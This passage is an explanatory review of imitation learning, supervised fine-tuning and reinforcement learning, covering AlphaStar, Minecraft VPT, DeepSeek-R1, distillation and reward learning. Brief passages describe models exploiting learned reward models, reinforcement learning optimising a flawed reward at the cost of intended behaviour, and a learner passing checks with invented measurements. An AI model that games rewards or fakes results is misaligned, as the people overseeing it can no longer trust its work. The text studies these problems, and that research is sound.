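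Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explain why exploration is hard. A policy that has learned to fight with ground units will lose more often if it builds aircraft and uses them badly, so reinforcement learning discourages it from building them. The policy would have to carry out a precise plan over thousands of steps by chance to find out that aircraft can be worth building.

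Their program AlphaStar (2019) used human games in several ways:

- It started as a clone trained on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent, then fine-tuned on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200.
- A KL penalty kept its action probabilities close to the clone's during reinforcement learning.
- In some training games, it received a summary of a human player's strategy, such as the first 20 units and buildings, and earned extra reward for following it.

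AlphaStar's opponents came from a *league* of current and past versions of several learners. Some learners, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the others and were often reset to the parameters learned by imitating human games. The league was meant to prevent learners from cycling through the same strategies, as can happen when strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

The fine-tuned clone had an average rating of 3,699 on the game's official online service, above 84 per cent of human players. Although it was fine-tuned on games by much better players, it played only about as well as the lowest-rated players in its main training set, who had ratings of about 3,500. After 44 days of league training, the final agents had ratings between 5,835 and 6,275, above 99.8 per cent of players.

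A smaller experiment tested the uses of human data. Its ratings use a different scale, where a program that never acts scores 0, the game's built-in "very easy" opponent scores 418 and its built-in "elite" opponent scores 603.

| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Clone alone, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the clone | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
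| The same, with the KL penalty and strategy summaries | 1,540 |

Without human data, reinforcement learning produced a player weaker than the "very easy" opponent. Starting from the clone produced a much stronger player, but almost all of that gain came from the clone itself, and reinforcement learning added only 84 points. The KL penalty, which stopped the policy from drifting away from the clone, added a further 380 points. Most of the improvement from reinforcement learning in this experiment therefore depended on keeping the policy close to the clone.

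The experiment covered one map and one pairing of the game's three factions, and had no exploiters. Each run lasted 10^10 steps, roughly a twentieth of what a learner in the full league processed. A longer run without human data might have performed much better, but DeepMind reported no such run at full scale. The table adds each use of human data on top of the previous ones, so it can't show what the KL penalty or the strategy summaries would achieve without starting from a cloned policy.

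Learning to play a complex video game doesn't always require human demonstrations. OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, learned by self-play without them, though its engineers supplied human knowledge in other ways. Vinyals and colleagues note that it beat a professional team and 99.4 per cent of online players, but with hand-designed rewards, simplified rules and some hand-written components.

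### StarCraft with less computing power

Two other teams followed AlphaStar's approach with far less computing power. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) processed training data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed. Its clone of human play beat the elite built-in opponent in 90 per cent of games. In several attempts with AlphaStar's training method, however, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks. Starting from a clone of varied human play was therefore not enough to keep the agent's play varied.

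To restore variety, they divided the human games by strategy, fine-tuned a separate clone on each group, and used these clones as starting points for some of the exploiters. They also wrote rules for basic facts about the game, such as which building is needed to produce a unit, so that the main agent didn't have to discover them. After 57 days, the program won 35 of 36 games against four expert players. The result depended on more human help than AlphaStar had used, because the team couldn't run as much exploration.

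*SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2021) tested how many human games a clone needs. Clones trained on 4,638 and on 105,034 games reached about the same peak, winning slightly over 70 per cent of games against the elite opponent. With the smaller set, the win rate fell rapidly after the peak, probably because of overfitting. The larger set gave better results once the team doubled the number of examples in each training step. Player quality made a clearer difference. With datasets of similar size, raising the minimum player rating from 4,300 to 5,300 improved the peak win rate by about 10 percentage points, to 85 per cent.

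These tests measured only how well the clones played, so they don't show how many games are needed to give reinforcement learning a good start. A clone trained on a few thousand games might learn one sound way to play but miss many of the strategies needed for later training. The final program, which started from a clone trained on the full set and fine-tuned on the best players' wins, beat two top professionals 2–0 each. It also used strategies that are rare in human games, so starting from a clone had not limited it to what people usually do.

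### Minecraft videos without recorded actions

Go and StarCraft servers store every move, but most recordings of people at work or play are videos, which show what happened but not the key presses and mouse movements that caused it. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) found a way to use such videos to train a model to imitate players of Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and building things.

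The team at OpenAI paid people to play while software recorded their screens, keys and mouse. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an *inverse dynamics model*, which works out the action at each moment from the frames before and after it. For example, if the view swings to the right in the next frame, the player must have moved the mouse. This is much easier than cloning, because a clone has to predict what the player will do next without seeing the result. The model identified 90.6 per cent of key presses correctly. It then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, and the team trained a clone on the labelled video. Later tests suggested that 100 hours of recorded play, costing about $2,000, would have been enough to train the inverse dynamics model.

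The clone learned to chop down trees and turn the logs into planks, and it sometimes made a crafting table, which players need for most tools. It averaged 0.19 tables per hour of play, while the paid players averaged 5.44. People press no key and leave the mouse still in 35 per cent of frames. Early clones often did so in over 95 per cent, until the team removed idle frames from the training data. The driving clone that brakes and never moves again fails in a similar way.

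The team then used reinforcement learning to teach the program to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, which usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes. The program pressed keys and moved the mouse 20 times a second. Collecting one log takes 60 consecutive presses of the attack button, so a policy that presses it half the time at random succeeds about once in 10^18 attempts, even when it faces a tree. The program earned a reward for each kind of item on the way to the pickaxe, and a full set of items up to an iron pickaxe was worth 24 points.

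| Starting policy | KL penalty | Average reward | Furthest regular progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | Almost none | Occasional sticks, no reliable supply of logs |
| Clone of all the videos | Yes | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
| Clone fine-tuned on the opening minutes of games | Yes | 25 | Iron pickaxes, some diamonds |
| Clone fine-tuned on the opening minutes of games | No | Stalled early | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

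The best program made an iron pickaxe in over 80 per cent of episodes, compared with 57 per cent for the paid players, who were given the same goal. It found diamonds in almost 20 per cent, compared with the players' 15 per cent, but made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent, compared with their 12 per cent.

Without the KL penalty, the program learned to reliably make only the four items its clone could already make. Baker and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. The videos showed people smelting iron, so the clone may have learned something about smelting, but it never got far enough in the game to use it. While reinforcement learning improved its tree chopping, nothing rewarded the later skills, and the updates could erase them before they became useful. Rajeswaran and colleagues kept a cloning loss in the hammering task for a similar reason.

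The penalty here reverses the order of the policies in the earlier formula, so it averages over the clone's actions instead of the learner's. It therefore grows especially large when the learner stops taking actions the clone often takes. Its weight started at 0.2 and shrank slightly after every round of training, to about 0.03 after 4,000 rounds, so that the penalty would not limit the learner indefinitely. The team also set the critic's initial estimates to zero instead of random values, which seemed to prevent damaging early updates.

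These comparisons are limited because each result comes from a single run. The run without the penalty used a learning rate about seven times lower, because at the normal rate the program didn't even learn to collect logs. The team chose the lower rate as the best of five, which makes the comparison fairer, but slower learning may still explain part of the gap. The rewards for intermediate items also gave every learner substantial guidance. The evidence for the cloned start is stronger, since the random policy got almost nothing even with those rewards.

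The program that started from the clone of all the videos mined iron ore but never learned to smelt it, probably because the clone was too unlikely to smelt iron even when it had the materials. This is a problem of coverage, and a clone's initial skill can be a poor guide to its coverage. The team also fine-tuned a clone on recordings of paid players building houses. Before reinforcement learning, this house-building clone made far more crafting tables than the clone fine-tuned on opening minutes, and it also made wooden and stone tools. In a preliminary test, the program that started from the house-building clone did better at first, but after 800,000 episodes the one that started from the opening-minutes clone had overtaken it and was more likely to smelt iron.

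## Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning in language models

Videos of Minecraft don't record key presses, so OpenAI's team had to infer them. Text needs no such inference, because each word is an action the writer took and the words before it are the situation in which the writer took it. Human writing therefore supplies far more cloning data than any robotics laboratory could collect, and a language model has learned a great deal from it before anyone writes a demonstration specifically for the model.

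### Text as states and actions

A language model writes one *token* (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. The state is the question plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and a finished answer is one path. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the usual cloning objective to the tokens of demonstrated answers.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of this objective on answers that contain a *chain of thought*, meaning reasoning written out before the final result. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens, so the demonstrations again leave almost every state unlabelled. During fine-tuning, the model always continues text from a demonstration, but in use it continues text it wrote itself. Language researchers call this form of distribution shift *exposure bias*.

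It is easier to start a language model partway through a task than a robot. While the model writes an answer on its own, the environment only appends each token it chooses, so engineers can start a run from any point in any text. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes methods in which the model continues from the opening of a demonstrated answer and the continuation is scored for reinforcement learning. Robotics researchers similarly start episodes along demonstrated paths. The advantage shrinks when the model uses tools or talks to a user, because tool outputs and user replies also become part of the text.

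Jiang and colleagues also show that SFT is equivalent to reinforcement learning with an odd reward. Suppose the model writes its own answers to a question x and receives a reward of 1/π(y | x) for reproducing the demonstrated answer y exactly, and 0 otherwise. The model writes y with probability π(y | x), which cancels the reward, so the average update is the same as in SFT. If the model would write y once in a million attempts, the reward for writing it is a million. This strong pull towards text the model is unlikely to write helps explain why too much SFT can do harm.

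### What the model can do after pretraining

In pretraining, a model learns to predict up to trillions of tokens of mostly human text, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adds a second, much smaller round of cloning.

Language models learn from text by writers who differ in skill and approach, and this text includes wrong turns, objections and corrections. It therefore contains many examples of states that follow a mistake, whereas a set of 50 clean robot demonstrations contains almost none. The text also shows the same skill in many forms, so the model is likely to assign at least some probability to several ways of solving a problem.

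The Chinese company DeepSeek found that its base model, before any reinforcement learning, solved 15.6 per cent of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would solve 0.1 per cent. At the base model's rate, about one attempt in six would earn a reward, while the random policy in Minecraft earned almost nothing even with rewards for intermediate items.

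### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) made the two-stage recipe well known in language modelling. People wrote answers to a range of prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-3 model on these answers. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second network, the *reward model*, to predict their preferences. Finally, OpenAI used the PPO algorithm to train the fine-tuned model to score highly on the reward model, with a KL penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned version. According to Jiang and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning in such systems supplies general knowledge, and reinforcement learning then improves a particular aspect of the behaviour.

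A reward model only estimates what people would prefer. In mathematics and programming, software can check answers directly, so reinforcement learning can run for much longer. DeepSeek used rewards from such checks to test whether a model needs SFT at all.

### DeepSeek-R1 with and without demonstrations

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes two models that DeepSeek trained from the same base model. R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning because the team suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model explored. R1 first learned from a small set of demonstrations.

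The algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has no critic. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and answer i, with reward r_i, gets the weight

A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If GRPO samples 16 answers to a problem and the four right ones earn a reward of 1, each right answer has a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts would therefore learn from only 1.6 per cent of its groups for that problem, so GRPO depends heavily on coverage, meaning that the model must already produce right answers often enough to sample some.

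R1-Zero earned rewards for correct final answers and for placing its reasoning between two markers. DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model for reasoning, because models learn to exploit a reward model's errors during long training. Another version of the report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives 10,400 training steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. Training included a small KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy, but every 400 steps the engineers replaced that policy with the latest version of the model. The penalty slowed the model's changes but, unlike the penalty in AlphaStar, did not tie the model to its starting point.

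R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, or 86.7 per cent with a majority vote over several answers. Its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, although it had seen no demonstrations of either. However, its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it was weak at writing and general questions.

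For R1, DeepSeek used four stages:

1. SFT on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), these included reasoning by R1-Zero that human annotators had filtered and corrected.
2. Reinforcement learning as for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. A second round of SFT, which *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) puts at about 600,000 correct reasoning answers by the model from stage 2 and 200,000 examples of other tasks.
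4. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of reasoning and general tasks. Reward models for human preferences came in only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led the model to exploit them.

The table shows Guo and colleagues' results in per cent.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
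| Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Precise instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Users' preferences (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

A few thousand demonstrations raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6 to 59.0 per cent and made it far better at following instructions than R1-Zero. It was still well behind R1-Zero in mathematics, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of demonstrations. Reinforcement learning then closed most of the gap on the AIME. The final R1 was much more useful in general, but R1-Zero still scored nine points higher on the olympiad test and four points higher on the science test.

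The comparison does not isolate the effect of the demonstrations, because R1 also went through more training stages and used different rewards. One of these, a reward for keeping to one language, slightly lowered performance in a separate test. The results still show that a strong base model can learn to reason through reinforcement learning without SFT. However, R1-Zero also depended on imitation, because its base model was pretrained on text.

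### When the rules change

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested how well supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning carry over to new conditions. In their card game, the model gets four cards and has to write an equation that uses each number once and equals 24. The prompt states the values of jacks, queens and kings, which were all 10 in training but 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right".

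The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on each task. They then trained the resulting models further with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows performance under the changed conditions, in per cent. For direction words, this is the percentage of single steps that were correct.

| What changed after training | Shared start | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
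|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, with cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, with cards shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Direction words, with scenes described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Direction words, with scenes shown as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Red cards instead of black | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Cities around the world instead of New York | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

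Two rules fit all the demonstrations of the card game: use the values in the prompt, or always count face cards as 10. More SFT moved the model towards the second rule. The training rewards could not distinguish the rules either, so the advantage of reinforcement learning must come from something else. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann et al., 2026) offers a plausible explanation. Reinforcement learning trains on text the model itself writes, so it disturbs existing knowledge less than SFT on someone else's text does. If so, a model that could already partly follow the rules in a prompt would keep that ability.

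The title of Chu and colleagues' paper is broader than the evidence. They used one model, and each training set had only one rule, which makes memorising easy. The gains from reinforcement learning on the changed card values were also small. SFT might do much better with more varied or better-chosen demonstrations. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) cites work in which relatively small models reasoned better after SFT on a stronger model's answers than after reinforcement learning, and proposes filtering the training data to narrow the remaining gap in generalisation.

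### Choosing a checkpoint for reinforcement learning

Different teams in a company often handle supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning, and the SFT team typically hands over the checkpoint with the best test score. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this practice by training hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and measuring their average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. In one set of experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy after SFT explained only 43 per cent of the variation in accuracy after reinforcement learning.

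Repeating the same demonstrations was one reason that higher accuracy after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) didn't always lead to higher accuracy after reinforcement learning. A Mistral model kept improving during SFT for up to four passes over the data, but its accuracy after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two. Eight passes gave higher accuracy than two after SFT, but clearly lower accuracy after reinforcement learning. Repeated SFT also raised a Qwen3 model's accuracy well above the base model's but lowered its accuracy after reinforcement learning. However, in most experiments, two passes over half of a set of demonstrations did better than one pass over the full set, both before and after reinforcement learning.

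The choice of demonstrations had a similar effect. Short solutions resemble what the model would write anyway, so SFT on the shortest ones raised its accuracy quickly. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy less than it did after SFT on solutions of varied length, and the final accuracy was lower.

Kang and colleagues found two measures that predict accuracy after reinforcement learning better than ordinary accuracy beforehand does. One is the loss on held-out demonstrations, which eventually rises with repetition even while test accuracy improves. The other is pass@64, or success within 64 attempts. For models trained on the same data source, both had a rank correlation of 0.90 to 0.95 with accuracy after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for ordinary accuracy. For models trained on different selections of demonstrations, the losses aren't comparable, but pass@64 had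 correlations of 0.94 and 0.98, compared with about 0.70 for ordinary accuracy.

The pass@64 result agrees with what Sun and colleagues found in robots, and with GRPO's need for at least one correct answer in a group. The held-out loss result is more surprising, because validation error was often a poor guide to a robot's performance. But Kang and colleagues used the loss to estimate how much reinforcement learning could still improve the model, not how well it currently performed. All their experiments used mathematics and GRPO, so other tasks and algorithms may behave differently.

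Chu and colleagues report a more extreme case, in which reinforcement learning from a checkpoint with far too much SFT could not restore performance on the changed card values. The model kept applying the rule from training.

Other researchers change the SFT objective so that the model keeps more of its earlier variety. One common method gives less weight to demonstrated tokens to which the model assigns low probability. If the weights come from the model in training, however, training reinforces the model's early preferences. PriFT instead computes the weights from a frozen copy of the model made before fine-tuning. With one weighting rule, this change alone raised pass@16 by almost 15 points on a Qwen mathematics model. Starting reinforcement learning from PriFT instead of other kinds of SFT improved the final average accuracy by up to 9.6 points. However, the low-probability tokens may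 be the ones that contain knowledge the model lacks, so Wang, Salzmann and colleagues recommend a second weighting rule for specialised subjects.

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead penalises changes to the most influential directions in the network's weight matrices. It reports that models trained this way usually do better after reinforcement learning. In its tests, the side effects of ordinary SFT on mathematics varied between models. Average performance on six tests outside mathematics fell from 47.3 to 41.1 per cent for a small Qwen model and from 54.1 to 52.7 per cent for a larger one, but rose from 41.6 to 43.3 per cent for a Llama model.

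### Tasks that give no reward without SFT

Chu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without SFT on the text version of the card game, and every run failed to improve. The base model wrote long, rambling answers from which the checking program could not extract an equation, so there was no reward to learn from. They attribute the difference from R1-Zero to the base model. DeepSeek's base model could evidently produce answers in a usable format often enough when given only a short instruction.

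Format matters even more for *agents*, models that act over many steps by issuing commands to software. A badly formed command can make a step fail even when the model has chosen the right action. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model in turn on mathematics, web search, online shopping tasks with up to 15 tools, and instruction following. They started with reinforcement learning for mathematics and instruction following because the base model already had the basic abilities. For search and shopping, they first fine-tuned the model on successful runs to teach it how to call the tools.

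Just before it was trained in shopping, the model completed 2 per cent of the retail tasks in one test. At that rate, about 72 per cent of groups of 16 attempts would contain no successes, and the share would be higher if the successes came from a few easy tasks. SFT and reinforcement learning together raised the completion rate to 34 per cent, but we can't tell from this figure how far reinforcement learning alone would have raised it.

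In some agent tasks, cloning expert demonstrations produces much of the performance. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* trained agents to imitate expert runs of household tasks and simple science experiments in a text-based simulator. It reports that these agents beat earlier systems even before reinforcement learning. They received a short summary of their progress instead of the full history, so the advantage comes partly from the agents' design.

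### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only raises the probability of answers it could already give. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reviews the evidence on both sides.

The main evidence for concentration comes from a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues. Models trained with reinforcement learning did much better on the first attempt, but their base models often caught up when given enough attempts. For example, a base model might solve problem A in 2 per cent of attempts and problem B in 1 per cent. Its chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) would then be 99 per cent for A and 92 per cent for B. If training raised its success rate to 90 per cent on A and lowered it to zero on B, average accuracy on the first attempt would rise from 1.5 to 45 per cent, while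 average pass@256 would fall from 96 to 50 per cent.

Qu also describes experiments by Zhao and colleagues, who controlled the mixture of texts used in pretraining. Across several algorithms and model sizes, reinforcement learning mostly amplified patterns the models had already learned from that mixture.

By contrast, Yuan and colleagues taught models two functions, f and g, but not the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and the skill carried over to new settings. Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to unfinished pretraining checkpoints. This improved success both on the first attempt and over many attempts, whereas SFT followed by reinforcement learning tended to narrow the range of answers. If this result holds more widely, the SFT stage causes some of the narrowing.

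Qu's own experiment tests when combining skills works. One operation, F, moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, so 52816 becomes 28165. The other, G, adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry, so 52816 becomes 82816. Each problem requires a sequence of two to four operations. Qu taught three small models both operations, then gave them 0, 100 or 300 demonstrations of sequences, and finally the same amount of reinforcement learning. The table shows success rates in per cent.

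| Model | Sequence demonstrations | First attempt, before and after RL | 64 attempts, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6 → 45 | 18 → 48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75 → 99 | 89 → 100 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0 → 48 | 0 → 50 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 55 → 98 | 63 → 99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 5 → 31 | 7 → 32 |

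All three models could carry out single operations almost perfectly, but without demonstrations of sequences, only Gemma improved during reinforcement learning. Its training logs show that beforehand it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and these rare successes were enough for it to start improving. For the other two models, one hundred demonstrations were enough.

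The improvements over 64 attempts are evidence against the strongest version of the concentration view. With 100 demonstrations, Qwen3 solved 18 per cent of the problems within 64 attempts before reinforcement learning and 48 per cent afterwards. Success on one problem changes parameters that the model uses on all problems, which can make a correct answer to a harder problem likely enough for the model to find it. Prakash and Buvanesh's model learned to solve hard graph problems from easier ones this way.

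Neither side can settle the question by sampling alone. As Qu points out, researchers can't distinguish an answer with zero probability from one with a very small probability using a limited number of attempts. A model given many attempts can also get correct answers by luck. If a question has 1,000 possible answers, random guessing finds the right one within 1,000 attempts 63 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore checked whether the reasoning behind some of the correct answers was valid.

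Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as an answer the model "could already give". A language model gives almost every text some probability, so a proof that the base model would write once in a billion attempts is technically within its range, but nobody would obtain it without training. The practical limit is the number of attempts the training budget allows. Within that limit, reinforcement learning can combine skills in new ways if some complete solutions turn up during training. Qu's tasks are small and artificial, so it remains uncertain how often this happens in real mathematics or programming.

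### Labels for the student's own text

Reinforcement learning with a checked answer may give a single reward for thousands of tokens. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) labels every token, but only in text the instructor wrote. On-policy distillation uses a teacher model's probabilities to label every token in text the student model generated. In the common version that Wang, Wang and colleagues describe, training minimises the same quantity as a KL penalty whose reference policy is the teacher.

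Suppose the student has just made an arithmetic slip. It assigns a probability of 0.8 to carrying on and 0.2 to the word "wait", while the teacher assigns 0.3 to carrying on and 0.7 to "wait". The KL divergence is about 0.53, and training makes "wait" more probable. A correct demonstration would not contain the slip, so it would have no label for this state.

This is close to DAgger with a model as the teacher. A model can label thousands of tokens per answer, which removes the main practical obstacle to interactive imitation. In theory, the advantage over copying the teacher's answers depends on conditions such as how often the teacher makes mistakes. The method needs a teacher that is better than the student and whose labels are still good when the student's text is unlike anything the teacher would write.

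Developers often use on-policy distillation to recover abilities that a model has lost in later stages of training. *ACLArena* (Wang et al.) shows how severe the loss can be. Each row of the table gives percentage success rates after one more training stage.

| Latest stage | Mathematics (AIME 2026) | Search (NQ) | Shopping (retail) | Instructions (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
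| Mathematics | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| Shopping | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| Instructions | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

Training on shopping tasks erased the gains in mathematics and nearly all of those in search, and training on instructions restored only part of them. An engineer can keep the best checkpoint from each stage and use it as the teacher for that stage's subject. Wang and colleagues found that, even with these teachers, recovering one ability in a shared network can weaken another. Their method first fine-tunes the model on good runs from all the subjects. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a small add-on module for each subject, and a routing mechanism combines the modules.

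### How developers combined the stages in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish few details of how they train their models, so most of the public evidence comes from other developers. Wang and colleagues' overview describes several of their recent systems. Many developers now improve separate specialist models or checkpoints with reinforcement learning and then combine their skills in one model, but they do so in different ways:

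- **On-policy distillation from several teachers.** DeepSeek-V4 uses this as its main way of merging specialists. MiMo-V2 also learns from several teachers, and Nemotron-Cascade 2 takes as teachers the checkpoints that did best in each category of tests.
- **On-policy distillation as a repair.** GLM-5 uses it as a final step to recover abilities that weakened during earlier stages.
- **SFT on the specialists' answers.** Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 learns from answers that passed a filter. A short round of reinforcement learning then works on safety, needless refusals and style, with some science and programming tasks mixed in to preserve reasoning.
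- **Merging parameters.** The makers of Rio 3.5 Open combined the weights of two existing models and then distilled a stronger teacher into the result.

SFT on the specialists' answers is simpler and more stable than on-policy distillation, according to Wang and colleagues, but it depends more on the data mixture and does less to correct the student's own mistakes. Published reports rarely compare the options under equal conditions, so a method's popularity is weak evidence that it works best.

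Cloning now often comes after reinforcement learning as well as before it, and models increasingly write the demonstrations. DeepSeek-R1 followed this pattern in 2025, when it was trained on 600,000 answers from an earlier version of itself. Jiang and colleagues found that researchers increasingly generate training answers with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which reasoning paraphrased by a language model sometimes made better training data than examples people wrote by hand, even when the paraphrases contained errors.

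## Whether the instructor's intended behaviour survives reinforcement learning

AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, which was exactly what its engineers wanted, so a higher return meant a better player. Most rewards only approximate what the instructor wants. One of the robot learners described earlier opened a simulated door every time, but with movements no real hand could make. If a reward leaves out something the instructor cared about, reinforcement learning can raise the return while the policy loses behaviour the instructor meant to teach.

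### The goals that fit one path

On the ten-by-ten grid, the instructor went right along the bottom row and then up the last column. Suppose the fifth row is newly sown grass, except for a paved square in the last column. The instructor's route keeps off the grass. Here are two possible reward functions:

- Reaching the goal earns 1, and every move costs 0.01.
- Reaching the goal earns 1, every move costs 0.01, and every step onto the grass costs a further 1.

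The demonstrated route earns 0.82 under both, and no other route earns more. The demonstrated route would also be optimal if the grass penalty were 0.3 or 50, or if all rewards were zero, since every route would then be equally good.

Suppose an engineer overlooks the grass and uses the first function for reinforcement learning. All 48,620 shortest routes then earn the same return, so the reward gives the learner no reason to stay on one of the only 220 that avoid the grass. If the goal is moved to the upper left corner, going straight up takes nine moves and earns 0.91, while going round over the paved square takes 27 moves and earns 0.73. Reinforcement learning therefore teaches the learner to cross the grass. Under the second function, crossing would earn −0.09, and an instructor heading for that corner would go round.

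*Inverse reinforcement learning* works out a reward function from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell identify a key difficulty: many reward functions make the observed policy optimal. They suggest choosing one that separates the observed policy as clearly as possible from worse ones. This produces a definite answer, but on the grid the chosen function could penalise all departures from the demonstrated route, even those that don't cross grass.

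More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because even perfect knowledge of the optimal behaviour leaves the reward ambiguous. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that if the instructor favours better actions without always choosing the best one, the engineer needs demonstrations with the same reward but two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, to resolve the ambiguity. On the grid, even one demonstration with the goal in the upper left corner would be informative. If the instructor goes round, accepting 18 extra moves to avoid one step on the grass, the penalty must be at least 0.18.

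### What copying can and cannot convey

A long-standing argument in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, is that imitation would remain difficult even with plentiful demonstrations. The instructor may be too skilled to copy. A rally driver might take a bend at 100 kilometres per hour, but a robot with slower reactions should take it at 60. The driver never goes that slowly, so a robot trained to copy the driver attempts 100 and leaves the road. The driver could slow down for the recording, but would first have to know what the robot can manage.

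Skilled demonstrations also contain little information about trade-offs. If a courier always delivers parcels on time and undamaged, nobody can tell from the deliveries whether a late parcel is better or worse than a dented one. A less capable learner may have to choose between delivering a parcel late and denting it.

It is also hard to check whether the learner has copied the instructor's behaviour well. A table of invented measurements can look just like a table of real ones, so a training method that compares only the finished tables would accept either. Rewards have the same weakness, because even a judge who knows more about the subject than the learner may not know how the learner produced a particular answer. Asking the learner to explain its work could help, but someone would then have to judge the explanations.

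Copying a person may still be better than reinforcement learning with a flawed reward. A poor copy of a careful driver may be clumsy, but a capable learner can become very good at the wrong task. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that when resources are limited, maximising a measure that covers only some of what people value can, in plausible settings, do unlimited damage to the rest. A perfect copy of a person would never do anything that person never does, but it would also be no more capable, and engineers usually turn to reinforcement learning because they want something better. They have tried to preserve the instructor's intentions by having people judge the learner's behaviour during training and by keeping the policy close to the clone.

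### Demonstrations and preferences in nine Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), the learner played nine games without access to the score, which the experimenters had blacked out on the screen. It learned as follows:

1. The experimenters trained a starting policy on human demonstrations.
2. The policy played, and an annotator compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and chose the one closer to the goal.
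3. A reward model learned to predict these choices. If it gave two clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, it predicted that the annotator would prefer the first with probability e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂). With totals of 2 and 1, this is 73 per cent.
4. Reinforcement learning improved the policy using the predicted rewards, while the annotator continued to compare new clips.

In most runs, the annotator was a program that preferred the clip with the better game score, so the experimenters could check the learned reward against the true one. With only about 1,000 comparisons, the method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. It also outperformed the human players in Pong and the racing game Enduro.

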